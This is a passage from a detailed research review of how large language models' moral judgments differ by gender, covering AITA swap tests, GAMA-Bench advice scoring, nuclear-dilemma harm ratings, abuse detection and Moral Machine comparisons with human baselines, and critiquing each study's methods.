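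All thirteen models sided with women most often, then with people who had neutral names, and then with men. Converted into percentages, the published bias scores mean that GPT-4o sided with the woman in about 60% of disagreements between a man and a woman. The other models ranged from 55% for Llama 2 70B to 82% for text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model. When Levy and colleagues tested nine models on 80 new disagreements written by GPT-4, the models still favored women, but the size of the preference changed. GPT-4o's figure rose to about 69%, while Llama 2 13B's fell from 56% to 51%.

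The models also tended to side with the spouse in the traditionally female role, whatever that spouse's name. That spouse was often resisting a demand, for example from a partner who had come home drunk and wanted sex, so the answers may reflect disapproval of the demand more than a view about gender roles.

This design probably makes the bias look larger than it would in ordinary use. The models had to pick one person, and when a model declined, the researchers reworded the question until it answered. People's preference for sparing women in the footbridge dilemma nearly vanished when they weren't forced to choose. The format also leaves out the explanations and advice that Si and colleagues examined. Because favouring one spouse always meant disfavouring the other, the results can't show whether the models viewed women favourably or men unfavourably.

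*Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements* (Bajaj, Lei and colleagues, 2024) used 908 pairs of very short stories that differed in the main character's gender. Ten models judged whether the character had acted morally, and could also answer "both" or "can't say". The share of pairs that received different answers ranged from 6% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 24% (GPT-3.5 Turbo). Between 63% and 88% of these differences favoured the woman. In one pair, a student looks up a video for a test and gets distracted by other videos. GPT-3.5 Turbo called this immoral when the student was Andrew, but when the student was Lily, it answered that such moments were natural and that breaks could help her learn.

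Bajaj and colleagues selected the stories from about 166,000 scenarios, using a GPT-3.5 model to find those where its answer seemed to depend on gender or where it was unsure. The 24% rate therefore does not measure how often a typical story would produce a different answer, and it is least informative for GPT-3.5 models because a related model selected the stories. The filter accepted differences in either direction, so it would not have created a preference for women, but it could have exaggerated an existing one.

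Even so, the results agree with the larger AITA study that every model favoured women and that most models, here seven of the ten, changed their answers most often in stories about romantic relationships. Eight changed their answers less often in family stories than in romantic ones. The researchers often swapped both genders at once, so these stories didn't separate the gender of the person who acts from that of the person affected. Separating the two is the main advance in Sharma and colleagues' work.

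### What a gender swap can get wrong

Bajaj and colleagues also swapped the partner's gender because, when they left it unchanged, the models based their explanations on the characters' apparent homosexuality. Changing one person's gender changes the type of couple, but if researchers change both, they can't tell whose gender affected the verdict. The best available solution is to test all four gender combinations and check non-romantic stories separately.

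Some swaps change the events as well as the genders. Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o several examples, including a story in which a man's pregnant wife says she is exhausted and his sister tells her to stop complaining. In the swapped version, the narrator is a pregnant woman who is insulted herself, rather than a man who sees his wife insulted. A different verdict on the two stories would not necessarily be gender bias. Such cases are probably rare enough to have little effect on the totals.

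Swapping the genders in a story can change its social meaning even when the rest of the wording stays the same. In one of the paired stories from Bajaj and colleagues, someone on a first date talks about shaving their armpits every day because they are so hairy. People would probably find this odd in different ways depending on whether a man or a woman said it, so a difference in a model's answers could reflect knowledge of social conventions more than a double standard about blame.

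Clues to the original gender can also survive a rewrite. Hobbies, jobs, clothes and ways of describing a quarrel may suggest a man or a woman after the pronouns have changed. These clues usually weaken a swap by giving the model mixed signals, which would tend to make the measured bias too small. The opposite problem arises when researchers make gender too conspicuous. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) asked nine models whether claims such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" were fair. Models tended to disfavour male subjects and to favour non-binary ones. But some versions inserted phrases like "as a man" or "a non-binary person" into a sentence about a raise, where few people would mention gender unless they thought it relevant.

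#### Rewriting by another model

Most large swap experiments depend on one model to rewrite the stories that other models judge. Fernandes and colleagues used Llama 3.3 to change the pronouns in their sentences, found errors, and then checked and corrected 3,850 sentences of about a line each by hand. Sharma and colleagues checked 50 of their tens of thousands of rewrites, though a typical AITA post in their study has around 350 words.

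A rewriting model may also make changes that nobody asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this in *RATE*, which tests reward models, the models that score other models' answers during training. They found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors, whatever else it had to change. Comparing an original with its rewrite then measures the effect of tidier writing along with that of the intended change. The contact-lens rewrites have the same flaw, since all three add the missing "an" to the original post's phrase "immature and asshole".

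Reber and colleagues propose rewriting each text twice. For a gender swap, a model would change a man in the text to a woman and then back to a man, and researchers would compare the two rewrites without using the original. Both texts would then have the same tidy style. The method works only if the model's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite.

Small edits can change a fair number of verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models on 2,939 AITA posts. They had another model remove a sentence, add an irrelevant one or change a detail such as the weather. These edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the 4 to 13% that changed when models judged the same text again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. They counted changes among five possible verdicts, so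 their rates should be higher than rates for a choice between two. Still, a flip rate of 5 or 10% after a gender swap could come largely from the rewriting.

Random errors and tidier spelling can't easily explain why the changes favour women in every model, and much more so when the counter-party's gender changes. For the rewriting to produce that pattern, GPT-4o would have to alter stories differently depending on the target gender. It might, for instance, make a counter-party's behaviour slightly gentler when changing him to a woman. Rewriting twice would not remove this error, because it depends on the direction of the change. The crowd workers could not have noticed it either, because each saw only one version of a story. A fairly cheap test would be to show readers both versions with the gendered words hidden and ask in which one the counter-party behaved better.

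## Does the pattern hold in open-ended advice and across current models?

The pattern holds for most models, but its size varies widely. In the largest test where men and women described the same misconduct and asked for advice, all ten models blamed the men more often. When researchers asked ten models about hurting a man or a woman to prevent a catastrophe, seven approved more readily of hurting the man, while three gave the same answer every time.

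### Advice for people who behaved badly

GAMA-Bench, a test by Si and colleagues, contains 1,298 posts in which the narrator has clearly done something wrong. In the intimate conflicts, the narrator might control a partner's money, invade their privacy or sabotage their career. The public conflicts include false accusations, stolen credit at work and quarrels over who should give way.

Language models drafted each scenario with placeholders for the people, and other models discarded drafts that hinted at anyone's gender or described behaviour that was not clearly unreasonable. A model then turned each remaining draft into a first-person post. The researchers added gender last, by mechanically inserting "I am a man" or "I am a woman" and, in the intimate posts, "my girlfriend" or "my boyfriend". This kept the tone of the two versions the same, whereas a model rewriting each one might have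 changed it.

The drafting models had instructions to avoid objects associated with either gender, so some of their stories are unusual. In one, a couple train together for bird-mimicry competitions, and the narrator secretly listens to the partner's practice recordings. Such stories contain few gender clues, but they don't much resemble what people usually ask a chatbot about.

The ten models wrote free-form replies, and another model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored each reply on six measures. The table shows GPT-5.4's results for intimate conflicts and the average gaps across all ten models.

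| Measure | GPT-5.4, male narrator | GPT-5.4, female narrator | Average gap, intimate | Average gap, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that condemn the narrator | 4.98 | 3.84 | 3.3 more for men | 1.2 more for men |
| Words that excuse or sympathize | 1.20 | 1.98 | 1.3 more for women | 0.9 more for women |
| Seriousness of the warning, from 1 to 5 | 3.07 | 2.66 | 0.40 higher for men | 0.04 higher for men |
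| Share of the reply spent on empathy | 9.6% | 15.5% | 9 points more for women | 4 points more for women |
| Share spent on correction | 69.3% | 60.8% | 14 points more for men | 9 points more for men |
| Replies that fully blame the narrator | 90.2% | 67.9% | 23 points more for men | 6 points more for men |

For the last measure, the scoring model classified each reply as holding the narrator fully responsible, blaming both people equally or mostly blaming the other person. GPT-5.4 shifted at least some of the blame to the other person in about 10% of its replies to men and 32% of its replies to women.

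The intimate gap appeared in all five types of conflict, ranging from 19 points for minor violence to 26 for invasions of privacy. It tended to shrink as the misconduct became more serious, presumably because serious misconduct is harder to excuse in anyone, but it did not disappear.

The models differed much more than the types of conflict did.

| Model | Men fully blamed, intimate | Women fully blamed, intimate | Gap | Gap when GPT-5.4 scored the replies | Gap in public conflicts |
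|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 76.7% | 39.3% | 37.4 | 40.7 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3 | 71.1% | 38.7% | 32.5 | 30.2 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.2% | 62.6% | 25.6 | 25.2 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.2% | 61.0% | 24.3 | 30.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 67.9% | 22.3 | 21.0 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% | 66.6% | 22.3 | 36.1 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.9% | 66.9% | 21.0 | 37.0 | 11.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 55.7% | 36.7% | 19.0 | 17.7 | 5.1 |
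| Qwen3.5 | 88.2% | 70.2% | 18.0 | 23.6 | 4.9 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 95.7% | 88.2% | 7.5 | 10.2 | 1.8 |

Kimi had the smallest gap in points, but it blamed nearly everyone, and its odds ratio was higher than MiniMax's (about 3.0 against 2.2).

### Why the intimate gap is hard to interpret

The intimate posts change both people's genders at once, comparing a man who wronged his girlfriend with a woman who wronged her boyfriend. The public posts change only the narrator's gender, and the other person remains "my coworker" or "the driver". The 23-point gap may therefore combine harshness towards male narrators with sympathy for female partners. Sharma and colleagues varied the two genders separately and found that the other person's mattered more.

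The six-point gap in public conflicts better estimates the effect of the narrator's own gender. But it doesn't show how much of the intimate gap comes from the partner's gender, because the two sets of posts also describe different conduct. Models may well apply stronger expectations to men as boyfriends than as drivers. Running the same intimate posts with "my partner" in place of "my girlfriend" and "my boyfriend" would help separate these effects.

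Every intimate post also ends by asking whether the narrator's reaction was reasonable and what the partner should do, while the endings of the public posts vary with the story. Asking what the partner should do can encourage the model to assign that person some responsibility. If models suggest actions for a boyfriend more readily than for a girlfriend, the question could widen the gap.

#### One model scores all the replies

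Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each reply fully blamed the narrator. Its input included the original post and identified the wrongdoer and the victim, so the narrator's gender was available to it. In its own advice, it fully blamed men 22 points more often than women, so it might also have judged the same wording as harsher when the reply was to a man.

Si and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5.4. The gap had the same direction under both scorers in 97.5% of 120 comparisons, and the average gap in full blame rose from 23 to 27 points in intimate conflicts and stayed at 6 in public ones. The gaps for individual models changed much more. Gemini 2.5 Pro's grew from 21 to 37 points, mainly because GPT-5.4 scored far fewer replies as fully blaming a woman. Rankings of the models by bias are therefore unreliable. Rescoring also can't rule out a bias that both scorers share, since GPT-5.4 had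 a 22-point gap in its own advice.

Better evidence comes from three people with backgrounds in sociology, who compared 200 pairs of replies without seeing the posts and judged which reply in each pair blamed the narrator more. The majority agreed with the scoring model in 78% of pairs. The researchers hid the narrator's gender, though a phrase such as "your boyfriend" in a reply could have revealed it. This check makes it unlikely that the scoring model produced a gap where none existed, but a model that made a real gap look larger could agree with the majority just as often.

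#### Too harsh on men or too lenient on women?

The comparison includes only male and female narrators, so it has no neutral reference point. The paper's title asks whether models are "harsher on male", but the same numbers would appear if models judged men correctly and women too leniently.

For many of these posts, the models are probably too lenient towards women rather than too harsh on men. The researchers chose posts that describe clear misconduct, so full blame will often be reasonable. In one example, a truck driver on a narrow cliff road pretends to be too shaken to reverse, so that another driver has to back up. Kimi told the male driver that "the manipulation is a problem" but congratulated the female driver on "a masterclass in de-escalation". The man got the better advice, although it was less pleasant to read.

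### Dilemmas about hurting a man or a woman

In another group of experiments, models approve or reject harm to someone. Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, asked GPT-4 whether it was acceptable to harass a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. They asked 50 times, each in a fresh chat, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and GPT-4 answered 1 every time. For harassing a man, the average was 3.34, close to the 3.61 for sacrificing a person of unstated gender.

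GPT-4 did not show the bias when asked about it more directly. When asked to rank harassment, abuse, torture and the sacrifice of one person by how wrong they were, it made no distinction between male and female victims. It usually ranked sacrifice as the most wrong and harassment as the least, although it had judged harassing a woman less acceptable than sacrificing someone. An auditor who only asked GPT-4 about its principles would have missed the bias.

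Fulgu and Capraro also wrote a longer story that varied both people's genders. A bomb disposal expert, Andrew or Amanda, can stop a nuclear explosion only by kidnapping and hurting an innocent person, Adam or Anna. GPT-4 rated each version 20 times. The published averages and differences give these levels of approval:

| | Violence against Adam | Violence against Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew uses violence | 3.85 | 1.75 |
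| Amanda uses violence | 6.40 | 3.10 |

Changing only the victim from Anna to Adam raised approval by 2.1 points if Andrew was the expert and by 3.3 if Amanda was. Changing only the expert from Andrew to Amanda raised it by 1.35 points if Anna was the victim and by 2.55 if Adam was. Changing both at once, as GAMA-Bench's intimate posts do, would have shown only the combined gap of 4.65 points.

Bolzoni and Capraro extended the short version of the test to ten models from nine companies. They asked each model 50 times whether it was acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The figures are average ratings on the same 1-to-7 scale.

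| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
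| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

No model was significantly more willing to hurt a woman than a man. The gap averaged 2.13 points for abuse and 0.78 for torture, but hardly any model was close to these averages. When the victim of abuse changed from a woman to a man, Qwen3.6's answer went from one end of the scale to the other, while Claude Fable 5's moved by about a quarter of a point.

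Claude Fable 5's small gap depends partly on the researchers' decision to exclude refusals. The model refused to answer 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman and none of those about abusing a man. Counting each refusal as strong disagreement would have lowered the average for abusing a woman from 4.79 to about 3.6 and widened the gap from 0.27 to about 1.5. A refusal may not mean strong disagreement, but excluding refusals probably makes the model look more even-handed than it is. All eight of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals also involved female victims.

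These results are further from everyday advice than the GAMA-Bench replies are. Nobody has done anything wrong yet, and the model is asked whether to permit harm rather than whom to blame. It may answer only with a number. The 50 answers also come from repeating one short question, so they measure a model's response to that question precisely but don't show how it would respond to other dilemmas. Bolzoni and Capraro cite research by Kumar and colleagues in which small, irrelevant changes to a prompt weakened or removed links between a model's answers and gender stereotypes.

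### What identical answers can and cannot show

Llama 4 Scout, Copilot and DeepSeek V4 Flash each gave the same answer 200 times. This is evidence of equal treatment on the question asked. A model that rejects all violence, or accepts all violence to prevent a catastrophe, applies a rule that doesn't depend on the victim's gender.

This result is weak evidence about anything else, because all three models answered at an end of the scale. A model that considered torturing a woman slightly worse than torturing a man could still answer 1 to both, since the scale has no lower number. A smaller catastrophe or a milder harm might move the answers away from the ends, which would leave room for a gap to appear.

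Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave torture the maximum rating whether the victim was a man or a woman, but its ratings for abuse differed by 5.5 points between male and female victims. If the researchers had asked only about torture, they would have found no bias in this model.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the same series as V4 Flash, also behaved differently in another test. It fully blamed men 24 points more often than women in GAMA-Bench's intimate conflicts. The two are separate models, so this doesn't prove that V4 Flash has a hidden bias. But a model giving advice about a quarrel can't rely on anything like a rule against all violence. It has to weigh what each person did, which gives gender more opportunity to affect its answer.

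### Abuse and sentencing

In GAMA-Bench, the narrator is always the wrongdoer. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (Prama, Fudolig and colleagues, 2026) covers narrators who describe a partner's harmful behaviour. It uses 475 posts from r/relationship_advice, each in all four gender versions. Four models answered a fixed set of questions about each version, including whether it described partner violence, defined to include psychological and economic harm. The table shows how often each model answered yes to that question.

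| Model | Man harms woman | Woman harms man | Woman harms woman | Man harms man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 16.2% | 12.2% | 14.8% | 17.1% |
| Grok 3 | 19.7% | 16.4% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.3% | 31.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 4 | 31.1% | 30.6% | 40.1% | 36.3% |

When the narrator was a man, every model recognized abuse less often if his partner was a woman than if his partner was a man. The odds ratios ranged from 0.50 for GPT to 0.83 for Gemini. Prama and colleagues conclude that men abused by women may need stronger evidence before a model recognizes the abuse.

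The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the odds ratios suggest. For different-sex couples, the most relevant comparison is between a man who harms a woman and a woman who harms a man, and that gap was only half a point to four points. For Llama, the main difference was between same-sex and different-sex couples. It recognized abuse of a woman considerably more often when her partner was also a woman, which a general leniency towards women wouldn't explain. The Gemini figures are also doubtful because the published results for female and male couples are identical on all ten questions, which looks like a copying error.

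Judgments of motive showed a clearer gap. Llama classified the partner as intending to exert power and control in 31.9% of posts about a man harming a woman and in 21.7% of the same posts with the genders reversed. The difference was four or five percentage points for GPT and Grok. A model could therefore label a woman's behaviour abusive nearly as often as a man's, but less often attribute it to an intent to exert power and control. No experts labelled the posts, so it is unclear which rates are most accurate.

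Sentencing recommendations follow the same pattern as the advice results. *The effect of prompt framing on AI-generated sentencing recommendations* (2026) tested six chatbots on a domestic assault with either a male or a female offender. The chatbots recommended lower sentences for the woman and rated her as less of a threat. Bolzoni and Capraro report that Lam and Mesch (2026) found several current models more lenient towards women who committed partner violence, but not towards women who committed other offences. As in GAMA-Bench, the clearest differences were in cases involving intimate partners.

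### Fairness and non-binary people

Few tests include anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. Fernandes and colleagues took 550 sentences from the justice section of ETHICS, half making fair claims and half unfair ones. In one of the unfair claims, the speaker claims to deserve a pet "because I am not responsible". The researchers wrote 27 versions of each sentence, varying the pronoun ("I", "you", "he", "she", "we" or "they") and whether the sentence mentioned the subject's gender.

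All nine models were less likely to call a claim fair when a man made it than when a woman did. The gap ranged from 2.4 percentage points for a small DeepSeek model to 14 for Gemma 2 27B. Most models judged claims by non-binary people fair even more often than claims by women. The gap between non-binary people and men was about 10 points for GPT-4o mini and nearly 30 for Llama 3.1 8B.

These are judgments about what someone deserves, so they show only indirectly how models assign blame. But they make it harder to explain the bias as a special concern for women, since non-binary people benefited more than women in most of the models. Models were also less likely to approve of a claim addressed to "you" than the same claim about "he", "she" or "they".

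Models were not more accurate about the people they favoured. At least five of them matched the benchmark's labels more often for men than for non-binary people, by 3 to 8 points. Most models already tended to call unfair claims fair, and mentioning that someone was non-binary seems to have made this mistake more common, so a harsher verdict on a man was sometimes correct.

### Do newer and larger models do better?

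Greater capability does not reliably reduce the gap. Si and colleagues tested several sizes of Qwen3 on the intimate posts. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), fully blamed 19.0% of men and 15.7% of women, while the version with 8 billion fully blamed 40.0% of men and 14.4% of women.

They conclude that increasing a model's size makes the bias worse, but their public posts don't show this for full blame. On those posts, the gap was 11 points against men for the smallest model and less than one point against women for the 8-billion-parameter version. The conclusion therefore depends on the kind of conflict and on the measure.

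Reasoning at length before answering did not help either. On the intimate posts, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that reasons first had a gap of 38 points, compared with 26 for a version of the same size that answers directly. Extra reasoning could lead a model to disregard the narrator's gender, which is irrelevant to whether they should have read someone's diary or spent someone's money, but it can also give the model more opportunity to justify the verdict it was already likely to give.

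Changes in the gender gap between successive model versions vary by company and by test. In intimate conflicts, the gap fell from 32.5 points in Qwen3 to 18.0 in Qwen3.5 and from 25.6 in GPT-5.2 to 22.3 in GPT-5.4, but it barely changed between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. On the nuclear dilemmas, the gap grew in OpenAI's models. In 2024, GPT-4 showed no significant gap for torture, with average ratings of 4.25 for a woman and 4.74 for a man, whereas GPT-5.5's ratings differed by more than four points.

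GPT-5.5 did become more even-handed on a question unrelated to blame. Fulgu and Capraro had asked three earlier OpenAI models to imagine who wrote various childish sentences. The models often attributed stereotypically masculine sentences to girls but rarely attributed feminine ones to boys. Bolzoni and Capraro found no such imbalance in GPT-5.5. Of the ten models they tested, two showed the old pattern, three the reverse, and five no significant difference. Improvement on one test of gender bias therefore doesn't guarantee improvement on another, and each new model needs its own test of blame. GAMA-Bench has no results for any Claude model. The newest model with a stated release date in these experiments, Claude Fable 5, came out in June 2026.

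## Are the models' gender gaps larger than people's?

When choosing whom to save in a car crash, many models released up to 2024 favoured women more strongly than people did. For blame, the available comparisons don't show that models have larger gender gaps than people. They compare the models with human verdicts on different stories, or with a single human rate that doesn't separate men from women.

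### Whom to save in a crash

The Moral Machine survey about self-driving cars provides the closest comparison between people and models, because both faced the same kinds of dilemma and researchers scored both the same way. People made about 40 million decisions in the survey, and researchers later turned its dilemmas into text for language models.

The survey's score for gender is the probability of sparing women minus the probability of sparing men, as *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) explains. The car always spares one of the two groups, so a score of 0.1 means it spares the women about 55 times in 100 and the men about 45.

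*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Llama 2 slightly favoured men, while the other three favoured women more than people did. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the test to 52 models.

| Judge | Score for sparing women | Women spared in 100 choices |
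|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.7 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 version | 0.5 | 75 |
| GPT-4 | 0.4 | 70 |
| Most models in a mixed group that includes Mistral and Command R+ | above 0.4 | more than 70 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 version | 0.2 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.1 | 55 |
| **People** | **0.1** | **55** |
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | below −0.1 | fewer than 45 |
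| Vicuna 13B | −0.2 | 40 |

Amplification was common among these models but far from universal. GPT-4's preference was four times as strong as people's, but GPT-4o's was no stronger, and several small models had the opposite preference.

The human score is less certain than it looks in the table. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto give it as 0.3 in their passage on the Claude models, which is probably a slip, since they use 0.1 everywhere else. But one part of the survey implies a score of about 0.3. When people chose between men and women with no traffic signal involved, they spared a car's passengers 32 percentage points more often if the passengers were women. Compared with 0.3, GPT-4's 0.4 would hardly be an exaggeration. But 0.1 is probably the fairer comparison, because the models' dilemmas also included traffic signals and other details that can outweigh gender.

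Another difference is that people in the survey saw the dilemmas as pictures, while the models read descriptions such as "an adult man, an adult woman, and a boy". Spelling out each character's gender may have made it more noticeable.

### Firm answers and strong preferences

GPT-4 had stronger preferences than people on most dimensions. It scored 0.5 for sparing pedestrians over passengers, compared with 0.1 for people, and 0.6 for sparing people who obey the law, compared with 0.3. Its gender score exceeded people's by about as much, so the gender gap may reflect generally stronger preferences more than a specific preference for sparing women. GPT-4o also had much stronger preferences than people for sparing pedestrians and people who obey the law, but it matched people on gender.

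Comparing one model with millions of people can make the model look extreme. If 55% of people would spare the woman, their score is 0.1. A model that gives sparing her a 55% chance, but always picks its most likely answer, will spare her every time and score 1.

This problem affects *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024), which tested 19 models in 107 languages, with each model set to give its most likely answer. GPT-4o mini, the model that differed most from people, tended to make the same choice nearly every time. Models with a stronger preference for saving women also differed more from people overall across six preferences (a correlation of 0.87). No other preference was as strongly correlated with the overall difference. Even Llama 3.1 70B, the model closest to people overall, differed from them mainly on gender.

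Taking only a model's most likely answer can also hide a gap. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) asked six models how acceptable it was to harm or insult a man or a woman for a greater good. Harming the man had a more permissive average rating than harming the woman in all 120 combinations of model, act and stakes. The most likely answers, which had to be whole points on the scale, showed a gap in only 85. A fair comparison with people therefore needs either a model's full range of answers or a human baseline that also reduces many opinions to one verdict, as AITA's does.

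### A contrary result

Vida, Damken and Lauscher's *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) gave seven models 6,500 Moral Machine dilemmas in ten languages and reported a slight preference for sparing men in every model it analysed. If that is right, these models favoured women less than people do. But three of the seven chose more or less at random, and Gemini 1.0 Pro had no significant preference about gender.

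Llama 3 70B preferred saving pets to humans, smaller groups to larger ones, low-status people to high-status people, and passengers to pedestrians. People prefer the opposite in all four cases. When bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested the same model, it favoured humans over pets about as strongly as people do.

One possible explanation is that Llama misunderstood the question. Vida and colleagues described whom the car would run over in each scenario and told the model to type "1" or "2". If the model typed the number of the group to save, all its preferences would appear reversed, including the one about gender. Models do misread these dilemmas. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 why it had spared less fit people, it often answered that fewer people would die, although the two groups were the same size.

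Vida and colleagues suggest another explanation for why their results differ from Takemoto's, though they did not test it. They told each model that it was a self-driving car and never mentioned a right answer, while Takemoto asked which case was "better for autonomous driving". A small change in the instructions may be enough to reverse a comparison with people.

### Do newer models still exceed people?

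*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) repeated the experiment with 75 model configurations, nearly all released in 2024 or 2025. Larger models made judgments closer to people's, and a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21%. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer.

That distance combines nine preferences, so it can shrink while the gender gap stays the same. This makes it a poor guide to whether a model exaggerates people's gender preference. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 was closer to people overall than any other model family, at a distance of 0.6 to 0.8, even though it preferred women much more strongly than people did. GPT-4o matched people on gender but was further away overall, at 0.9 to 1.0.

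The tests of 2026 models have no human comparison group. Bolzoni and Capraro say only that several models leaned in the same direction as people, who tend to protect women from harm. GPT-5.5 rated abusing a man and abusing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse about five points apart on a seven-point scale. Separate groups of people differed by only 0.3 points on a ten-point scale in their willingness to push a man or a woman in front of a trolley.

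GPT-5.5 may exaggerate the human preference, but those two questions involve different acts and different stakes. Stakes strongly affect the models' answers. *When the Top Answer Decides* found gaps of at most 0.22 points for harassment, abuse and torture when nothing was at stake. A human baseline would require asking people the same question the models were asked.

We also can't infer whom a model will find at fault from whom it prefers to save. GPT-4o didn't favor saving women in a crash more than people did, but it sided with the woman in about 60% of the marital disagreements that Levy and colleagues wrote. We don't know whether people would have sided with her as often.

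### Romantic conflicts with the genders swapped

In *SOCIALGAZE*, Vijjini, Menon and colleagues (2024) tested blame directly. They took about 300 AITA posts about conflicts between a man and a woman in a relationship and swapped both people's genders. Four models then judged each story with a male narrator and with a female one. The paper's prompting method, SocialGaze, has a model summarize the story and list what each side did before giving a verdict.

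| Judge | Male narrator at fault | Female narrator at fault | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 38.6% | 28.3% | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.9% | 20.2% | 7.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.5% | 20.7% | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Vicuna 13B | 34.5% | 32.1% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Forum | 18.6% | 18.6% | see below | see below |

(The odds ratios leave out the few cases in which a model gave no verdict.)

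The forum's two figures are equal because they count the same verdicts twice. The forum judged each story once, as its narrator wrote it, and the researchers applied that verdict to both versions. The figures would be equal however biased the forum was, so they don't show that the human gap is zero or that all four models amplified it. For example, if men wrote half the posts and the forum blamed 25% of the men and 12.2% of the women, both columns would still contain the overall rate of 18.6%.

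All four models were harsher than the forum towards narrators of both genders. The forum's rate of 18.6% is an average over stories that men and women originally wrote, so it is not the correct rate for either gender. GPT-3.5 was less than two points above that rate when the narrator was a woman and about nine points above it when the narrator was a man, but this doesn't show that it judged women correctly and men unfairly.

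Vijjini and colleagues' data could support a better comparison without new human verdicts. The forum's blame rates for male and female narrators in the original posts would show the gender gap in the human labels, and the models' blame rates on those posts would show whether they widened it. This comparison still couldn't separate the effect of a narrator's gender from the effect of their conduct, but the people and the models would have judged the same posts.

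GPT-3.5's odds ratio of 1.53 is almost identical to the 1.52 that Betti and colleagues found when they matched similar posts by men and women, but the two figures don't show that GPT-3.5 is about as biased as the forum, because they measure different things. GPT-3.5's figure comes from romantic conflicts in which both people's genders changed, while the forum's comes from stories on many topics and concerns only the narrator's gender.

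### The larger swap test beside the forum's verdicts

Sharma and colleagues tested newer models on far more stories. The table shows their results for a man in conflict with a woman and for a woman in conflict with a man, alongside the forum's blame rates for male and female narrators.

| Judge and stories | Men at fault | Women at fault | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, swapped stories | 6% | 2% | 4 | 3.1 |
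| GPT-5 mini, swapped stories | 23% | 13% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Llama-70B, swapped stories | 11% | 6% | 5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen-32B, swapped stories | 30% | 20% | 10 | 1.7 |
| Forum, all posts | 31% | 17% | 14 | 2.2 |
| Forum, matched posts | 20% | 14% | 6 | 1.5 |

The models' odds ratios are approximate because they come from rounded percentages. DeepSeek's could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 4.6.

Every model has a smaller gap in points than the forum's 14 for all posts, and only DeepSeek has a higher odds ratio. But the forum's figure includes differences in what men and women did, while the models judged men and women for the same conduct. A model could therefore respond to gender much more than people do and still show a smaller gap than the forum's.

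The matched posts are a better baseline, but they give no clear answer either. All four models have higher odds ratios than the forum, but only GPT-5 mini and Qwen have larger percentage-point gaps. DeepSeek has the highest odds ratio but the smallest percentage-point gap because it hardly ever blames anyone.

The human estimate is also imprecise. Its confidence interval of 2 to 10 points corresponds to odds ratios of roughly 1.15 to 2.1 if the overall rate of blame stays the same. The odds ratios for GPT-5 mini, Llama and Qwen fall within that range, so even if the stories were perfectly comparable, these figures would not show that those three models are more biased than the forum.

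#### Whose gender changed?

The most serious mismatch is that the swapped stories in the table change both people's genders, but in some of the matched pairs the two narrators' opponents have the same gender.

When only the narrator's gender changed, the models' gaps were between 0.9 and 1.6 points, below the human interval of 2 to 10 points. On this comparison, the models look less biased than people. Whether the models look more or less biased than the forum in this experiment therefore depends on which versions of the stories one compares.

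A fair figure lies between the two. Suppose half of the matched pairs compare a man in conflict with a woman to a woman in conflict with a man, and the counter-parties in the other half have the same gender. GPT-5 mini's gap would be about 10 points in the first half and 1.6 in the second, or 5.8 overall, which is close to the forum's 6. The true mix of pairs could easily raise or lower this figure.

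#### Which stories did they judge?

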